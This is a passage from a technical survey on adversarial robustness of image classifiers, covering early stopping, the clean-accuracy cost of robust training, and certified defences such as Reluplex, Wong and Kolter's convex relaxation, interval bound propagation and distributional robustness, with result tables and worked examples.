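Stopping training early worked as well as most of the improvements other researchers had proposed. TRADES, which balances clean and robust accuracy, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues reached 43.2% with ordinary PGD training by keeping the best version of the network. They chose that version using the test images, which makes the figure slightly optimistic, but they found that the TRADES result also depended on early stopping. Some of the apparent progress in training methods between 2017 and 2020 therefore came from a better choice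 of when to stop.

Neither changing the size of the network nor standard regularization removed the overfitting. Adding unlabelled images was the only remedy that sometimes did better than early stopping, which fits the later success of generated images. In the experiments behind their scaling formula, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images that the networks saw almost all of them only once and had little opportunity to memorise them.

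### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for the networks on RobustBench, using published accuracies for ordinarily trained networks. For about half of them it had to use a closely related architecture, so the last column gives the result for exact matches only.

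| Data set and limit | Robust networks | Average loss of clean accuracy | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

These losses are much larger than those robustness caused in most of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's engineering examples. They are averages over several years of work, and the best recent networks do better. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on RobustBench. But it trained on 300 million additional images and the ordinary network did not, so robustness probably reduces accuracy by more than this gap. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison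 reaches 99.5%.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to the attack used in training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier trained on few examples. The first feature is the signal, equal to r/2 for positive examples and −r/2 for negative ones. The other features are random noise. An attacker may change only the signal, by an amount ε smaller than r/2, so the sign of the first feature always gives the correct label.

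If there are more noise features than training examples, the noise alone can separate the examples by some margin γ. The maximum-margin classifier then weights signal and noise in the ratio (r/2 − ε) to γ. Training against the attack brings the two classes closer together along the signal but leaves the noise unchanged, so the classifier relies more on noise.

Clarysse and colleagues simulated this with r = 12, 1,000 features and 50 examples. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, γ is about 4.5. For an attacker with ε = 4, their formula gives roughly these error rates:

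| Training | Signal to noise | Error on unaltered data | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 to 4.5 | almost 0 | 0.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4 | 2 to 4.5 | 0.4% | 19% |

The same effect appeared on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a 2 × 2 square of the image with a black mask. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training on small subsets of the training images, but a lower error on large subsets.

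The result depends on the attacker being able to concentrate on the signal. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for a small limit on the absolute-sum norm. Under the maximum norm, adversarial training penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values. In this example, most of that sum comes from the 999 small weights on the noise, so training would tend to move weight back to the signal.

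## Guarantees from relaxed and distributional versions of the problem

A better attack can lower the robust accuracy measured with PGD or AutoAttack. Classical robust optimization, by contrast, guaranteed that a factory plan satisfying the robust counterpart would meet its limit for every value of the data in the uncertainty set, including values nobody had tried. From 2017 onwards, researchers used two tools from robust optimization, relaxation and duality, to obtain similar guarantees for neural networks.

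### Lower and upper bounds

PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, whereas a guarantee requires an upper bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, puts the two together:

loss at the perturbation PGD finds ≤ largest loss over S ≤ loss computed from a relaxation

With several classes, the margin against a wrong class is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. If every margin has a proven positive lower bound over S, no perturbation in S can change the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under any attack.

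That gap can contain real errors. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) attacked an image of a handwritten eight using 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts, with ε = 0.1, and the network still classified it as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

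### Exact verification

An exact answer is possible in principle for a ReLU network. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that linear constraints on the inputs and outputs can express robustness. Two inequalities keep each pixel within ε of its original value, and another requires some wrong class to score higher than the correct one.

ReLUs make a network hard to verify, because a naive search may have to solve a separate linear problem for each of the 2ⁿ on-off combinations of n units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ problems for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. As with the hard robust counterparts, no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

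Their algorithm, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints, then repairs violations of those constraints a few at a time. It splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the repairs aren't enough. Katz and colleagues used it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that small perturbations of certain inputs don't change the advice. By comparison, the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues has about 230,000 hidden units.

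### Wong and Kolter's relaxation

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) gave up exactness for a bound they could compute during training. They cite the 2009 robust optimization textbook and Xu and colleagues' paper on support vector machines, and describe their method as the next step after Mądry's in connecting adversarial examples with robust optimization.

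Let u be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and h = max(0, u) its output. Suppose we know that u stays between p and q for every allowed perturbation. If p and q have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off, and h is a linear function of u. If p is negative and q is positive, Wong and Kolter replace the bent line h = max(0, u) with the smallest convex region that contains it, a triangle:

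h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, h ≤ q(u − p)/(q − p)

Because the triangle also allows outputs that the real unit can never produce, the relaxed network can reach every output of the real network and some others. If none of these outputs changes the predicted class, the real network's prediction cannot change either. Solving a linear program gives the relaxed network's smallest margin.

The one-input network whose gradient pointed the attacker in the wrong direction shows how this works. Its score is 0.5 + x − 6 max(0, x − 0.1), and a positive score is correct. For x within 0.2 of zero, u = x − 0.1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the triangle gives h ≤ (x + 0.2)/4. The score is then at least:

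0.5 + x − 6(x + 0.2)/4 = 0.2 − 0.5x

This is linear in x, so the dual-norm formula applies again and gives a lowest value of 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The network is therefore safe at ε = 0.2. The bound is exact here because the real score at x = 0.2 is also 0.1.

Solving a linear program for each image and each wrong class would take too long during training. Wong and Kolter instead use the program's dual, in which any permitted choice of variables gives a valid bound. They show that the dual has the form of a network much like the one that computes ordinary gradients, with one free number between 0 and 1 for each ReLU that may be on or off. They set this number to q/(q − p) instead of searching for the best value, so one backward pass gives a bound.

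1. Bound the sums entering the first layer of ReLUs. These are linear in the image, so the dual-norm formula gives their exact range.
2. Mark each ReLU as always on, always off or uncertain, and relax the uncertain ones.
3. Use the dual to bound the sums entering the next layer, and continue to the last layer.
4. Bound the margin against every wrong class from below.
5. Compute the cross-entropy as if all these worst margins occurred at once, and take a gradient step in θ to reduce it.

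No simple rule finds the perturbation with the largest cross-entropy over ten classes, so step 5 takes the worst case for each wrong class separately, even if no single image could produce them all. The result is an upper bound because cross-entropy rises whenever a margin falls. The step doesn't rely on Danskin's theorem, since the objective no longer contains a maximum. The guarantee holds for whatever parameters training produces, provided the final bound is good enough.

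The table gives accuracies from Wong and Kolter's experiments. The third data set contains sensor recordings of human activities.

| Data set | ε | Ordinary training, clean | Certified training, clean | Certified training, under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.93% | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 90.64% | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 95.05% | 92.20% | 78.48% | 78.10% |
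| SVHN | 0.01 | 83.99% | 79.62% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

The bound is useful mainly for networks trained to reduce it. For the ordinary networks, it certified no images in any of the three collections, even though PGD attacks failed on 18% of the MNIST images.

The same calculation works on new, unlabeled images. If the bound shows that every input within ε of an image receives the same answer, the image cannot be a misclassified alteration, within that limit, of one that the network classifies correctly. This check detects every adversarial example within the limit, but it also flags some ordinary images, at most 5.82% of the MNIST test set. Searching for the largest ε that the bound can certify for each image gives a proven lower limit on its radius of stability. For correctly classified MNIST digits, Wong and Kolter found values of around 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.1 after certified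 training.

The main drawback was the amount of computation. Training the small MNIST network took five hours, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. The exact procedure has to send a separate vector through the network for every input pixel and every uncertain ReLU. Wong and Kolter call this completely infeasible for ImageNet.

### Interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues used a much cruder relaxation, interval bound propagation, which stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. If the inputs to a linear layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is an increasing function, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

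Interval bounds don't capture how units depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network computes max(0, x) in two separate units and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. Interval propagation bounds each unit separately by [0, 1], so it gives [−1, 1] for the difference, as if the first unit could receive x = 1 while the second receives x = 0.

The triangle relaxation gives the exact answer here because both units are always on. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation also loses information because it relaxes the two units separately. At x = 0 each unit can take any value from 0 to 1/2, so the difference can be anywhere in [−1/2, 1/2], while intervals still give [−1, 1].

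In the one-input network with ε = 0.2, the hidden unit lies between 0 and 0.1. The interval bound on the score is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the bound fails to certify the network even though it is robust.

Although the interval bound is loose, it trained better networks than tighter bounds did in most of Gowal's experiments. Training finds weights for which the interval bound is nearly tight. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and a slow solver that searches the on-off cases certified 32.04%. The worst-case loss has to be introduced gradually. Gowal and colleagues started with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss, then slowly raised ε and increased the weight of the worst-case loss to one half.

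Interval training also benefited from its speed. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with intervals, 8.5 with seven-step PGD and two minutes with a faster, approximate version of Wong and Kolter's method. De Palma offers another reason the loosest relaxations train best: their bounds change more smoothly as the weights change.

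### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Gowal and colleagues trained networks of similar sizes with all three methods and attacked them using 200 steps of PGD and 10 restarts. For most certified figures, they ran the slow solver for up to ten minutes per image, followed by a linear relaxation, and counted unresolved images as vulnerable. The ImageNet figure comes from intervals alone.

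| Data set and limit | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.30% | 96.27% | – |
| | Wong and Kolter's method | 86.48% | 73.84% | 73.08% |
| | Intervals | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 84.46% | 57.99% | – |
| | Wong and Kolter's method | 63.99% | 54.89% | 50.04% |
| | Intervals | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 79.67% | 24.05% | – |
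| | Wong and Kolter's method | 28.97% | 21.86% | 20.79% |
| | Intervals | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | PGD | 48.48% | 29.97% | – |
| | Intervals | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

A dash means that no useful bound was available in reasonable time. A PGD-trained network may still withstand every perturbation of an image, even if no one can prove it.

At 8/255, the interval-trained network did better under PGD than the PGD-trained one, but only for the network sizes in the study. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 39.9% for Gowal's interval-trained network under an attack of the same length.

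### The price of a certificate

These figures support the usual objection to certified training, that it lowers accuracy too much or works only for tiny perturbations. Compared with PGD training, interval training lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point on MNIST and by thirty on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On the reduced ImageNet images, where perturbations were limited to a single brightness level, the interval-trained network's clean accuracy was lower than the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack.

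Wong and Kolter reply that being fooled even once could be extremely harmful in some applications, and that empirical defences keep failing against new attacks. A better attack cannot lower a certified accuracy. These are good reasons to want certificates, but they do little to justify using a classifier that gets half of its unaltered images wrong. The certificate also does not cover changes outside the norm ball, such as simple rotations or the specially made glasses that fooled face recognition, both of which Wong and Kolter mention.

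Later researchers tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by combining the two bounds. De Palma describes a method called CC-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the margin under attack and the margin's interval bound:

(1 − t) × margin under attack + t × interval bound on the margin

This is adversarial training at t = 0 and interval training at t = 1. In the one-input network at ε = 0.2, a gradient step from x = 0 gives a score of 0.3 and the interval bound is −0.3, so t = 1/3 gives 0.1, which happens to be the true minimum. Nobody knows the right t for a real network, and the average is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true minimum, so a separate verifier has to provide the certificate after training. Modern verifiers divide the problem into cases and use relaxations to discard most of them.

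According to De Palma, losses of this type produce the best certified networks for the maximum norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places intervals at the core of all recent leading methods. But De Palma finds that certified networks have standard accuracy "far from ideal" and balance accuracy and robustness less well than networks trained only against attacks.

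De Palma proposes using a PGD-trained network as a teacher. A second network trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a term that pulls the values in its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. De Palma approximates the worst case of this term over S from below with an attack and from above with intervals. On standard image collections, the teacher improved the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness for several training methods. The new networks had much higher certified robustness than their teachers, which suggests that PGD training learns useful features even though the robustness it produces is hard to prove.

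Other certificates suit the Euclidean norm better. If moving the input changes the margin by at most K times the distance moved, a margin of m certifies a radius of m/K. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a single K for the whole input space is often much too large to be useful. Randomized smoothing gives a certificate that holds only with high probability.

### A penalty in place of a limit

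Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, kept the network exact and changed the attacker's problem. They start from the worst case over all distributions within an average transport distance ρ of the data. For a deep network this is intractable for arbitrary ρ, so they remove the limit and charge the attacker for distance instead. For each example x, the attacker solves:

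max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ c(x′, x) ]

Here c is the transport cost of moving x to x′, usually the squared Euclidean distance, and γ is the penalty per unit of that cost. A larger γ makes the attacker move x less, which means less robustness.

A large enough penalty weight γ also makes the problem easy. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most K per unit of distance, the loss can curve upwards at a rate of at most K. When c is half the squared distance, subtracting the penalty γc adds downward curvature of γ in every direction. If γ exceeds K, the loss minus the penalty is therefore concave, and gradient ascent quickly approaches its only maximum.

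For example, suppose moving an input by a distance d raises the loss by d + d², which has curvature 2. With γ = 6, the attacker maximizes d + d² − 3d² = d − 2d². This has a single peak at d = 0.25, where it equals 0.125. With γ = 1, the attacker maximizes d + d²/2, which keeps rising, so the penalty no longer limits the attack.

Strong concavity also makes the model's update reliable, because a strongly concave function has only one maximizer, which rules out the ties that caused the problem. Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent then approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, at the same rate as in ordinary nonconvex training, though that point may not be the best possible model. Errors in the inner search add a fixed amount of inaccuracy.

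### What the distributional certificate covers

The certificate comes from duality, through a 2016 result by Blanchet and Murthy on transport distances. For any γ, the largest average loss over distributions within distance ρ is at most:

γρ + average of the penalized maxima

If every example behaves like the one above, then at γ = 6 each moves by 0.25, which requires a budget of 0.25²/2 = 0.03125. For this budget, the bound on the increase in loss is 6 × 0.03125 + 0.125 = 0.3125, which equals the true increase. For a budget of 0.08, the bound with the same γ is 0.605, while the true increase is 0.56. The certificate is valid for every budget but is tightest at the one the attacker used in training.

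It covers the weaker attackers who may spend at most ρ on each example as well, but it bounds the average loss and doesn't certify individual images. It also has several conditions:

- The loss must be smooth in the input, which excludes ReLU. Sinha and colleagues use a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit.
- The price must be high enough for concavity. In their main MNIST experiment, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. With a larger budget it failed to be for more than 10%, and they describe the method in that range as a heuristic like any other.
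- The proof of convergence doesn't cover costs based on the maximum norm. Changing a pixel that isn't the most altered one leaves the maximum norm unchanged, so the penalty adds no downward curvature in that direction.
- Extending the bound from the training examples to the whole population adds a statistical error term. This can be prohibitively large for a deep network, and Sinha and colleagues leave it out of their graphs. The bound for a given set of test examples doesn't need this term.

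The networks in the main MNIST experiment kept at least 99% clean accuracy. They matched or outperformed networks trained with FGSM or PGD against small perturbations, but did worse against large ones, especially in the maximum norm. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, a slowdown similar to that of other adversarial training methods. A thesis from Darmstadt, *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, later used a distributional model as a framework for two other defences, FGSM training with random starts and randomized smoothing.

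### Comparison with the older approximations

Certified training uses a conservative approximation, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski advised for hard problems. Their factor α measured how much the uncertainty set would have to grow before every decision the approximation rejected would actually fail. In the one-input network, intervals certify any ε below 0.157, and the true limit is 0.22, so the corresponding factor is 1.4.

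No fixed factor of this kind holds for all networks. Suppose the score is 0.5 + M max(0, x) − M max(0, x), computed with two separate units. The score is always 0.5, so no perturbation causes an error. But around x = 0, interval bounds certify robustness only for ε below 0.5/M, and the triangle relaxation only for ε below 1/M. Both limits shrink towards zero as M grows. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski guaranteed a factor of at most π/2 for convex quadratic constraints in a box, whereas Gowal and colleagues had to show by experiment that their bounds were tight for the networks they trained.

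The older approximations were also convex in the decision, so software could find the best decision they allowed or prove that they allowed none. Certified training still has to minimize a nonconvex function of θ. When it fails to certify an image, the cause may be a loose bound, poor optimization or a network too small for the task, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.
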